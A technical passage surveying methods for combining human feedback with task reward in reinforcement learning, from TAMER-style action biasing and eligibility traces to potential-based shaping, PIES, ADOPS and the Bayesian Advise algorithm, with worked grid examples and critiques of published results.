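In all these tests the teacher had finished before the agent began to learn from task reward. But a teacher may want to step in partway through learning, when the agent has picked up a bad habit. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, let the feedback model and the action values develop together. Two of the authors acted as teachers. They started training after 0, 20 or 60 episodes, stopped ten episodes later, and left the agent to learn alone until episode 500. They ran ten sessions for each combination of teacher, starting time and method, for a total of 120.

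Action biasing beat Sarsa(λ) alone at every starting time, both over the whole run and in the last 100 episodes. Its average reward per episode was between −98 and −104, depending on the starting time and the quality of the feedback model. Reward shaping averaged between −131 and −162 and did worse than Sarsa(λ) alone, though not always significantly. It helped while the teacher was present, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the teacher stopped and took about 100 episodes to recover.

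Some of the feedback models were so flawed that a TAMER agent following them would have driven back and forth forever from certain starting positions. Action biasing did about as well with these models as with the sound ones because the agent also learned from the task reward.

When a teacher can arrive at any time, a weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule no longer works. If feedback begins at episode 60, a weight that loses 2% per episode has already fallen to 30% of its original size. The weight should also differ between states, since a teacher who has corrected the car's behaviour at the bottom of the valley may have given no feedback about the top of the slope.

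Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, give the fullest account of their solution, the eligibility module. It describes each situation by a list of features f, each between 0 and 1, which measure how close the agent is to various reference points. For every feature the agent keeps a trace e, also between 0 and 1, which records how recently the teacher trained it nearby. The module works in three steps:

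1. While the teacher is training the agent, every trace rises in proportion to its feature: eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ).
2. While the teacher is not training it, every trace shrinks by a constant factor.
3. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it computes the weight for the present situation as β = k × Σeᵢfᵢ / Σfᵢ.

The fraction in the last step is a weighted average of the traces, in which the features closest to the present situation count most. The constant k is the largest weight that feedback can have.

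Suppose there are only two features, one for the valley floor and one for the slope, and k is 100. The features are 1 and 0.1 on the valley floor, and 0.1 and 1 on the slope. After five training steps on the valley floor, the traces are 1 and 0.1. The weight is then 100 × (1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.1 ≈ 92 on the valley floor and 100 × (1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.1 ≈ 18 on the slope.

| | Weight on the valley floor | Weight on the slope |
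|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 training steps on the valley floor | 55 | 11 |
| After 5 training steps on the valley floor | 92 | 18 |
| After 100 episodes without training | 9 | 2 |

The last row uses the decay from the experiment with Setapen, which reduced the weight to about a tenth over 100 episodes. In that earlier version, a trace jumped to the level of its feature at the first feedback. In the 2012 version, the trace builds up over several steps, so a new teacher can still see and judge what the agent has learned on its own.

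The same method works for control sharing if the features describe only the state and the agent follows the feedback model with probability min(β, 1). During live training, however, the agent may switch between two policies from one step to the next, and this erratic behaviour is hard to judge.

Knox and Stone tested both methods with one of themselves as the teacher. The teacher began training the agent either immediately or after it had learned alone for 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of Cart Pole. A session took about eight minutes on Mountain Car and fifteen on Cart Pole. Each condition had three runs, for twelve per task, which is too few for statistical significance. Action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa(λ) alone in every condition. The smallest gain was from late training with control sharing on Cart Pole, where the agents still received almost twice as much reward as with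 Sarsa(λ) alone.

Early training gave a higher average over the whole run, but a teacher who arrives late need not make the agent start again. Knox and Stone compared the agents over equally long periods, counted from the start of training. Agents that had first learned alone did better than agents trained from scratch in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. The agents that had first learned alone had also received fewer episodes of training.

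### Why guiding the choice works best

Across these experiments, methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with the update. Writing out what the agent tries to maximise shows the difference. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the predictions for successive steps, the two totals are:

reward shaping: (r₁ + βH₁) + γ(r₂ + βH₂) + γ²(r₃ + βH₃) + …

action biasing: βH₁ + r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

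Reward shaping sums predicted feedback over all future steps, with the same discount factor as the task reward. Action biasing counts only the feedback predicted for the next action, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 for feedback, as TAMER does. If the teacher has already considered an action's later effects, summing the feedback counts those effects many times.

This explains the delayed collapse on Mountain Car, where the discount was 1. Knox and colleagues used a maximum weight of 10 for reward shaping. At that weight, a predicted feedback of +0.5 turns the task reward of −1 into +4, so the agent can keep collecting positive reward by driving on without reaching the goal. This loop takes time to appear because the updates pass the predicted feedback from state to state gradually.

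Action biasing and control sharing also suit the purpose of the feedback, which is to help the agent explore. They steer the agent towards actions the teacher favours, and the agent then learns from the task reward how good those actions are. Reward shaping affects exploration only indirectly, by changing the action values.

The experiments do not completely isolate this effect. In 2010, feedback faded on a schedule only in reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, so part of their advantage over the other five methods may come from the fading. The retest also kept the weight in value augmentation constant, so its comparison with action biasing has the same problem. Reward shaping is the better comparison, because its weight faded and it still did worse. The evidence is also limited to two small control problems, and the researchers themselves did most of the live training.

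### What a hand-set weight costs

The designer has to choose the weight β, and the choice can change which action the agent takes. At the junction with three actions, the agent using action biasing goes left if β is below 0.77, straight if it is between 0.77 and 6, and right if it is above 6. The right weight depends on the units of the reward, the range of the feedback model and how far apart the action values are, which the designer does not know before learning starts. In the 2012 experiments, the maximum weight for action biasing was 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on Cart Pole. Control sharing avoids the problem of units because p is a probability, but the designer still has to choose how high p starts and how quickly it falls.

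Feedback is meant to reduce the experience an agent needs, but finding a good weight by trial takes additional experience. Trying four to six weights on Mountain Car, with only one run of 500 episodes each, takes 2,000 to 3,000 episodes. The published comparisons don't count the episodes used to find the weight and report each method at its best weight, so they show what a method can achieve after tuning. A designer who has to guess the weight should expect worse results, especially from reward shaping.

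Alternatively, the agent can set the weight. Knox and Stone describe 2011 work by Sridharan on a simulated football task in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. The agent used action biasing and gave feedback more weight the more often the feedback model and the action values favoured the same action. Agreement suggests that the feedback is reliable, but feedback changes the agent's choice least when it agrees with the action values.

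The eligibility module adjusts the weight according to when and where the teacher trained the agent, but not how consistent the feedback was. If the teacher praised an action five times in one state, and in another praised it three times and scolded it twice, the traces in both states would be the same.

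## When does Q-learning still find the best policy after feedback is added?

A badly chosen weight on the feedback slows learning and, depending on where the feedback enters, can leave the agent with the wrong policy however long it trains. The best policy here is the one that collects the most task reward in the long run. Two kinds of design guarantee that Q-learning can still find it. In one, the feedback influences only which actions the agent tries. In the other, the feedback enters the reward in a form that changes every policy's total reward by the same amount.

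### Feedback that changes only the choice of action

Because Q-learning is off-policy, Watkins and Dayan's proof covers any way of choosing actions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Action biasing and control sharing change only how the agent chooses actions, so under these conditions the Q-table would still converge to the correct values even if the teacher were wrong about every move.

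However, persistent wrong feedback can make the agent try the best action very rarely. Suppose the teacher always scolds the agent for moving right from the top-middle square of the six-square grid. The feedback model predicts −1 for that move and 0 for the other three, the weight β is 10, and the agent uses the softmax rule with τ = 1. While all action values are still 0, the agent moves right about once in 66,000 visits. The guarantee still holds because the probability is above zero, but few training runs would last long enough to benefit from it. Under ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.1, random choice alone picks each of the four moves once in 40 visits on average, however large β is.

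If exploration fades too quickly, the guarantee fails. Suppose the chance of trying the best action is 1/2 on the first visit, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent will keep trying the action for ever. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and half of all agents would never try the action. A designer who reduces random exploration while strong, mistaken feedback stays in place risks an agent that never tries the best action.

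An agent can also have a correct table of values and still choose the wrong move. If β stays at 10, the agent scores moving right at 9 − 10 = −1 and moving up at 8.1, so it bumps into the wall forever. The designer has to shrink β to zero or switch the feedback off once training ends.

Sarsa lacks this protection during training because it learns the value of what the agent actually does. Suppose mistaken praise makes the agent step into the pit on half its visits to the top-middle square and move right on the other half. The average value there is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5, so Sarsa learns a value of 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 for the move from top-left to top-middle. The agent comes to prefer bumping into the wall, which is worth 0. From the same experience, Q-learning learns a value of 8.1 for the move to top-middle. Sarsa can recover if the influence of the feedback fades while the agent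 still explores, but if the feedback is permanent, so is the change in Sarsa's values.

### Potential-based shaping

Under ordinary reward shaping, Q-learning may converge to a loop that collects praise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step

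F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once, when the agent arrives in the state, and subtracted once, when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The last term shrinks to zero in an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero in a run that ends because the designer gives the final state a potential of 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it.

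In the grid, let the potentials along the safe route be 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 0 for the goal and the pit. The discount is 0.9. Moving right from the top-middle square then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and stepping back costs 1.3. An agent starting in the top-middle square could do three things:

| Behaviour | Sum of added rewards | Task reward, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then down to the goal | 0.6 − 0.9 × 4 = −3 | 9 | 6 |
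| Back and forth for ever | (0.6 − 0.9 × 1.3) / (1 − 0.81) = −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Down into the pit | −3 | −10 | −13 |

A single step in the loop can still earn a positive reward, but the loop as a whole gains nothing over any other behaviour. The optimal value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change.

The potential must be 0 in final states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Grześ that breaking this condition can change the policy the agent learns. If the pit had a potential of 22, stepping into it would be worth −10 + 0.9 × 22 − 3 = 6.8, more than the 6 for reaching the goal. A potential that the agent learns will not be 0 in final states unless the designer forces it to be.

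Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so it is safe only if the designer knows more about the task. The one familiar exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a much simpler design has the same effect. One agent receives the added rewards and starts with a table of zeros. Another receives only the task reward, but each of its action values in state s starts at Φ(s). If both go through the same experience, their corrections are identical at every step:

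with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)

with starting values: r + γ max [Q(s′,b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Suppose both agents' first move is right from the top-middle square, with a learning rate of 0.5. Both errors are 0.6, so the first agent's entry rises from 0 to 0.3 and the second agent's from 3 to 3.3. The difference between the entries stays at 3. Because this difference is the same for all four moves, greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection pick the same actions for both agents. The equivalence may not hold if the selection rule depends on the absolute size of the values, or if a neural network replaces the table.

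The result also shows why even a perfect potential may not speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examined this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true best state values as potentials. Under such a potential, a best action has a correct value of 0 and every other action has a negative value. In the six-square grid, the four moves from the top-middle square would have values of 0, −0.9, −1.71 and −19. If the table starts at 0, trying the best move leaves its value at 0, the same as every untried move, so the agent may still have to try the bad ones. If the table starts at −0.5, the first try raises the best move's value above the rest.

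Lowering every potential except those of final states by 0.5 has the same effect as starting the table at −0.5. This doesn't change which policy is best, but Müller and Kudenko found that shifting the potential this way also improved learning with neural networks.

### Advice about actions

A state potential is awkward for a teacher who wants to say that "right" is the correct move. It gives all actions in a state the same starting value, so it cannot favour one of them until the agent has begun to learn. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of state and action. They proposed two versions:

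look-ahead advice: F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the next action

look-back advice: F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action

The look-ahead terms cancel along a run as before, but they leave −Φ(s,a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. Suppose the teacher assigns a potential of 1 to moving right from the top-middle square and 0 to everything else. The correct values of "right" and "up" in that square are 9 and 8.1. After shaping, the agent learns 8 and 8.1, so it prefers "up" and bumps into the wall, although the teacher meant to encourage "right". The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), which restores the values to 9 and 8.1.

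With this correction, tabular look-ahead advice is equivalent to initializing each action value to Φ(s,a). It is therefore also equivalent to Knox and Stone's value augmentation when Φ(s,a) = cH(s,a).

Look-back advice instead shifts the learned action values by −Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. The agent has already taken that action, so the shift is the same for every action it can take now, and the agent doesn't need to add anything back when choosing one. Wiewiora and colleagues worked out the theory only for look-ahead advice.

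### Turning any advice into a potential

Potentials for actions are still hard to choose. A person who wants to reward a move would naturally give it +1, but using +1 as a look-ahead potential produces an immediate reward of −1 if the next state-action pair has a potential of 0. To avoid this, the person would have to set potentials for everything that can follow the move, which requires knowing how the environment works.

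Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, let the agent find the potential. Their method, which later work calls dynamic potential-based advice, takes any advice reward A(s,a) and works as follows:

1. Start with Φ(s,a) = 0 everywhere.
2. After each step, update Φ like an action value, but with −A(s,a) as its reward: Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + η[−A(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)], where η is a learning rate.
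3. Add γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) to the task reward, using the new potential for the arrival and the old one for the departure.

Once Φ has converged, Φ(s,a) equals −A(s,a) plus the discounted average of the next potential, so the added reward equals A(s,a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the total added reward also cancels to −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of learning. By this argument, if Φ started at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back and the best policy would stay the same.

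They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an advice reward of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse as it discovered a loop, while the agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice. On a pole-balancing task, the method beat three other ways of shaping the reward and, once tuned, learned reliably within about 30 episodes. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise a game-playing agent live through a potential-based framework.

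The two claims about the method conflict. If the added reward becomes A(s,a) on average, the agent is learning from the task reward plus the advice, and the converse result of Ng and colleagues rules out a general guarantee that this sum preserves the best policy. The mistake is in the cancellation. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the remaining terms add up to −Φₜ(s,a), the potential at that moment, which is no longer zero. A potential that depends only on the state can change over time without this problem, because the remainder is the same for every action.

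In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2020) confirmed that good advice speeds the method up. They also showed that bad advice, which the original experiments had not tested, can make the agent settle on a worse policy. They derived a correction for this flaw, but good advice no longer helped once it was applied.

An example with a single choice shows both effects. Going left ends the run with a reward of 5, going right ends it with a reward of 4, and the advice gives +2 for going right. Both learning rates are 0.5, and the corrected method adds back the current potential.

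| Times the agent has gone right | Learned value | Potential | Corrected value | Value without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −1.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| In the long run | 6 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Without the correction, the value of "right" ends up at 6, above 5 for "left", so the agent follows the bad advice. With the correction, the value of "right" settles at the true 4, but until then the advice makes "right" look worse than it would without any advice. If "right" had been the better move, the agent would have taken longer to discover that with the same advice.

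Behboudian and colleagues propose a different method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. PIES leaves the task values unchanged and biases the agent's choices towards the advice with a weight ζ that starts at 1. After every episode, ζ falls by 1/C, where C is the number of episodes the advice should last. Once ζ reaches 0, the agent learns as it would without advice. PIES is much like action biasing with a fading weight, but it also counts the advice expected over future steps. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

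### Correcting only the harmful part

PIES has to remove good advice along with bad. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe a method, ADOPS, that lets shaping rewards continue for as long as they do not change which actions are best. A neural network serves as a critic and estimates the task reward and the shaping reward separately. V_E and Q_E are the state and action values for the task reward, and V_I is the state value for the shaping reward. For each shaping reward F, the agent computes

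Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

which is the extra reward that would make the action exactly as good as the policy's average on both counts together. If the action is worse than average in task reward and Ω is not positive, the agent adds Ω minus a tiny amount to the shaping reward. If the action is at least as good as average and Ω is positive, the agent adds Ω. Otherwise it leaves the shaping reward unchanged.

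Suppose V_E is 5, V_I is 1 and the action ends the run. An action with a task value of 4 and a shaping reward of 3 has a combined value of 7, above the average of 6. Ω is −1, so the shaping reward drops to just under 2 and the combined value to just under 6. An action with a task value of 5.5 and a shaping reward of 1.5 also has a combined value of 7, but it keeps its shaping reward because its task value is above V_E.

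The proof requires that training not settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. It also requires sufficiently accurate value estimates, but a critic has little data early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction.

The methods were tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that an agent seldom finds any by chance. The shaping reward was a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, not human feedback.

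| Method | How it protects the best policy | Result compared with the uncorrected bonus | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Takes back all bonuses on the last step | Never earned any game reward | 1 per version |
| GRM | Takes back each bonus one step later | Worse (p = 0.009 and 0.031 for its two versions) | 10 per version |
| PIES | Shrinks the bonus to zero by halfway through training | Good at first, then fell and did not recover (p = 0.059) | 20 |
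| ADOPS | Corrects the bonus from the start | Higher average, no significant difference reported | 20 |
| ADOPES | Phases the correction in | Better (p = 0.038) | 20 |

PBIM failed because it takes back a bonus thousands of steps later, and the amount it takes back has to grow to offset the discount. Over 4,500 steps at a discount of 0.99, that amount grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and the agent learned to stand still. All versions of ADOPS beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. Their advantage over the uncorrected bonus is less certain, since it was significant for only one version and on one game. A teacher's feedback may also behave differently from a curiosity bonus, which an agent can compute at every step.

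### A language model's score as the potential

A language model can judge far more states than a person could, and potential-based shaping looks like a safe way to use its judgments. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose a system in which a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant c. They argue that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are.

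Nobody has yet shown that this shaping helps an agent learn. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the guarantee by calculation on a problem with three states. Four different potentials, one up to 20 times the size of the reward, left the best policy unchanged. Their one reinforcement learning experiment used a small world with a key and a locked door. Querying the model at every step would have taken weeks, so they switched the shaping off by setting c to 0 and tested only the subgoals. The agent with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and the ordinary agent in 28.1%, but each had only three runs and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. The subgoal never advanced in any run, because the program that checked for completion did not recognise the model's wording.

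The formula can also change which policy looks best when the agent switches subgoals. When the agent arrives in s′, the added reward uses the score for the old subgoal g. If the agent has just completed g, the next step subtracts the score for the new subgoal g′, so the two terms do not cancel and γ[Φ(s′,g) − Φ(s′,g′)] remains. With c = 1 and a discount of 0.9, an agent whose score drops from 1 to 0.1 at the switch keeps a bonus of 0.81, so a policy that completes more subgoals can look better than one that earns more task reward. This problem could not appear in the three-state check, because its potentials depended only on the state. Using Φ(s′,g′) on arrival would make the terms cancel, but the agent would also have to store each score, since a language model may rate the same state differently when asked twice.

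### Speed and faulty rewards

These guarantees cover the policy that learning eventually reaches, but not how long it takes to get there. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. The agent in the grid has the same problem under action biasing, since it tries the right move only once in 66,000 visits. On Montezuma's Revenge, PIES met its guarantee but still lost most of what it had gained, because the agent needed the bonus to find any reward. Positive results about speed are rarer and narrower. Bahrpeyma cites a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that certain shaping rewards reduce the experience one kind of exploring agent needs.

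The guarantees also define the best policy by the task reward alone. Suppose a garden robot earns reward only for reaching the shed quickly, the shortest route crosses a flowerbed, and the owner scolds the robot every time it takes that route. Under action biasing with a fading weight, the robot avoids the flowers for a while and then goes back to crossing them. Under potential-based shaping, the best policy also crosses them, because it is still the one defined by the faulty reward. The owner's feedback can permanently change the outcome only if it changes which policy is best, for example as a permanent penalty in the reward. The designer then loses the protection against a teacher's mistakes and has to judge whether the reward or the teacher is more likely to be wrong.

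## How are right and wrong labels turned into probabilities?

A designer who uses action biasing has to decide how much reward a label is worth, and the label doesn't specify an amount. The Advise algorithm in *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead compares how likely the labels would be if the action were the best one with how likely they would be if it were not. It does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. The only information it requires about the teacher is the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct.

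### Labels for a single action

Suppose a teacher has labelled one action in one state u times as right and v times as wrong. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the correct answer and that mistakes arise on the way to the agent, for example when a finger slips. Each label is then correct with probability C, whether or not the action is the best one. They also assume that errors are independent, so one mistaken label does not make the next mistake more likely. The number of "right" labels then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

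if the action is best: Pr(u, v) = K × C^u × (1 − C)^v

if it is not: Pr(u, v) = K × (1 − C)^u × C^v

K is the number of orders in which the labels could have arrived, which is the same in both cases. The prior is uniform: before any labels, the action is as likely to be best as not. Bayes' rule then divides the first expression by the sum of the two. K cancels, and so does every pair of one "right" and one "wrong" label. Only the net label count Δ = u − v remains:

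Pr(best | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This formula lets the agent distinguish two cases that the eligibility module treats alike. If C is 0.8, an action with five "right" labels is best with probability 99.9%, while one with three "right" and two "wrong" labels is best with probability 80%.

The feedback likelihood L, the probability that the teacher comments on an action, does not appear in the formula. If the teacher is equally likely to comment on good and bad actions, the probability of silence is the same in both cases and cancels, as K does, so Advise learns nothing from silence.

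The formula is easier to read as odds. Each net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is best by C/(1 − C), and each net "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. The table shows how many labels an agent needs to be at least 99% sure that an action is best when it really is.

| Consistency C | Factor per net label | Net labels needed | Average number of labels to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
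| 0.55 | 1.22 | 23 | 230 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, and labels change nothing. When C is below 0.5 the factor is less than 1, so the agent treats "wrong" as evidence for the action, which is sensible if it knows that the teacher usually mislabels actions. The agent has to be told C in advance, and Advise uses one value for every state. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) has the agent estimate C for each teacher.

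The assumption of independent errors matters most when a teacher repeats a mistake. Five net "right" labels at C = 0.8 multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, because five independent mistakes would be very unlikely. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If the teacher simply repeats the first label, the five labels provide no more evidence than one, and the odds should rise by a factor of only 4.

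The formula is also correct only if the teacher mislabels the best actions and other actions at the same rate. Suppose a lenient teacher says "right" to 80% of best actions but also to half of the others. A "right" label should then multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a "wrong" label should divide them by 2.5. A "right" and a "wrong" label would no longer cancel, so the agent would have to count them separately.

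Finally, Advise applies every label to the action the agent has just taken. Griffith and colleagues leave late feedback to future work and refer to Knox and Stone's method of dividing credit among recent steps. One of the paper's reviewers thought Advise might cope with delays anyway because it already allows for some wrong labels, which is plausible if the teacher is only occasionally late. But a teacher who is always one step late will keep labelling the wrong action, and each label will strengthen the agent's error.

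### When only one action is best

The formula above judges each action separately, so it allows a state to have several best actions or none. With n actions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Griffith and colleagues assume instead that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind, which leaves only n possibilities. If that action is a, the labels for a should be mostly "right" and the labels for all other actions mostly "wrong":

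Pr(a is the best action) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent can divide all these weights by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the net counts, because that number is the same for every action. What is left is much simpler:

Pr(a is the best action) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(a)

These probabilities make up the feedback policy, π_F. For example, suppose an agent can go left, straight on or right, and the net label counts are +2, 0 and −1. At C = 0.8 the factor per label is 4, so the weights are 16, 1 and 0.25. Dividing by their sum, 17.25, gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. Going straight has no labels, but its probability has fallen from one third to 0.06 because praise for going left is also evidence against the other two actions.

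This makes each label more informative, but it assumes that each state has only one best action, which is false in many tasks. In the six-square grid only one route is safe, but an open room may have many equally short paths. Griffith and colleagues made the assumption true in their experiments by adding a reward of −10 to every extra best action. The rule still works tolerably without this correction. If a teacher gives two net "right" labels to each of two good actions out of four, the weights at C = 0.8 are 16, 16, 1 and 1, and each good action gets a probability of 47%. If all four labels go to one action, its probability is 99%.

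The two formulas are consistent but answer different questions. Both treat the teacher's errors as independent, and they differ only in how many best actions they allow. The weight in the second formula is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability from the first. For the action with two net "right" labels, p is 16/17, or about 0.94, and the weight is 16. The reviews of *Policy Shaping* published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, include the complaint that the formulas contradict each other, because the paper first says that an action's chance of being best does not depend on the labels for other actions and then makes it depend on them.

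### Bayesian Q-learning

To combine the labels with what the agent has learned from task reward, Advise also needs the probability that each action is best according to the agent's own experience. An ordinary Q-table cannot supply these probabilities because it does not record whether values of, say, 9 and 8 came from thousands of visits or from two.

Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, replace each number in the table with a probability distribution over its possible values. They assume that the return after an action varies between runs and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean is the action value. The agent knows neither the mean nor the spread, so it describes its uncertainty about both with a normal-gamma distribution. This takes four numbers: the best guess m for the mean, a number λ for how much evidence supports that guess, and two more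 for the spread. After the agent observes a return, its updated belief is also a normal-gamma distribution, so only the four numbers need to change.

The agent does not observe complete returns while it is still acting, so it uses the reward r and its own estimate for the next state s′, much as in Q-learning:

m ← m + [r + γm′ − m] / (λ + 1), then λ ← λ + 1

Here m′ is the largest of the best guesses for the actions in s′. The update is the Q-learning rule with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Griffith and colleagues start with λ = 0.01, so the first experience moves the guess 99% of the way to the new estimate.

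In Q-value sampling, the agent draws one random value from its belief about each action's value and takes the action with the highest draw. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the probability, under its beliefs, that the action is best. For Advise, the agent repeats the draw many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. The resulting proportions are the value-based policy, π_R.

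Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler version that shows the effect of experience well. They keep an ordinary Q-table and treat each value as uncertain, with a standard deviation of σ/√N after N visits, where the designer chooses σ. Suppose σ is 10 and two actions have values of 9 and 8:

| Visits to each action | Standard deviation | Chance that the action worth 9 is best | Softmax probability at τ = 1 |
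|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 76% | 73% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 73% |

The softmax rule uses only the values, so its probabilities do not change as the agent becomes more certain.

In Bayesian Q-learning, the uncertainty in the agent's estimates tends to shrink too soon. The update treats the estimate for the next state as if the agent had observed that return, and Dearden and colleagues warn that this may lead the agent to stop exploring and settle on a poor action. They also treat the beliefs about different actions and states as independent, which they concede is probably false, since the value of a move depends on the values of the moves that follow it. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its best guesses still converge to the correct values and the uncertainty disappears.

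Griffith and colleagues counter the early certainty with an additional exploration parameter, θ, which they tuned by hand until the learner did well without feedback. They settled on 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger. Advise replaces the hand-set weight on labels, but the learner it was paired with still had a hand-tuned parameter, which differed by a factor of 5,000 between these two small games.

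### Multiplying the two policies

Advise combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the value-based policy in the three-action example favours going straight. The combined policy then depends heavily on C:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net label count | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Value-based policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
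| Feedback policy, C = 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Combined, C = 0.8** | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Feedback policy, C = 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Combined, C = 0.55** | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Two net labels from a fairly reliable teacher are enough to outweigh the agent's own preference, but the same labels from a teacher who is barely better than chance only raise the probability of going left from 0.20 to 0.29.

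For the product rule, Griffith and colleagues cite a technical note by two astronomers, who wanted to classify stars and quasars from several kinds of measurement. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, derive the rule from Bayes' theorem in a slightly longer form:

Pr(a | labels, experience) ∝ Pr(a | labels) × Pr(a | experience) / Pr(a)

Pr(a) is the prior probability that a is best, which both sources already include. Without the division, the agent would count it twice. For example, if both sources start from a 70% prior for one of two actions and there is no evidence yet, their normalized product is 84%, and dividing by the prior brings it back to 70%. Advise can leave out the division because its prior is the same for every action.

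The rule also requires the labels and the agent's experience to be conditionally independent. This means that if we already know which action is best, the labels must tell us nothing more about the rewards the agent happened to receive. This can fail when the teacher judges by results. Suppose Pac-Man makes the best move, but the ghost unexpectedly turns and catches him. The agent lowers its estimate of the move, and the teacher, having seen Pac-Man die, labels it as wrong. Both errors come from the same bad luck, but multiplying the probabilities counts them as two separate reasons to avoid the move. A teacher who knows the game well enough to ignore the outcome would not cause this problem.

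A reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already express reliability. If C is close to 0.5, the feedback policy is almost flat, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. Research on merging several people's opinions supports this view. Dietrich contrasts weighted averages of probabilities with the rule that follows from Bayesian principles, which multiplies them without weights.

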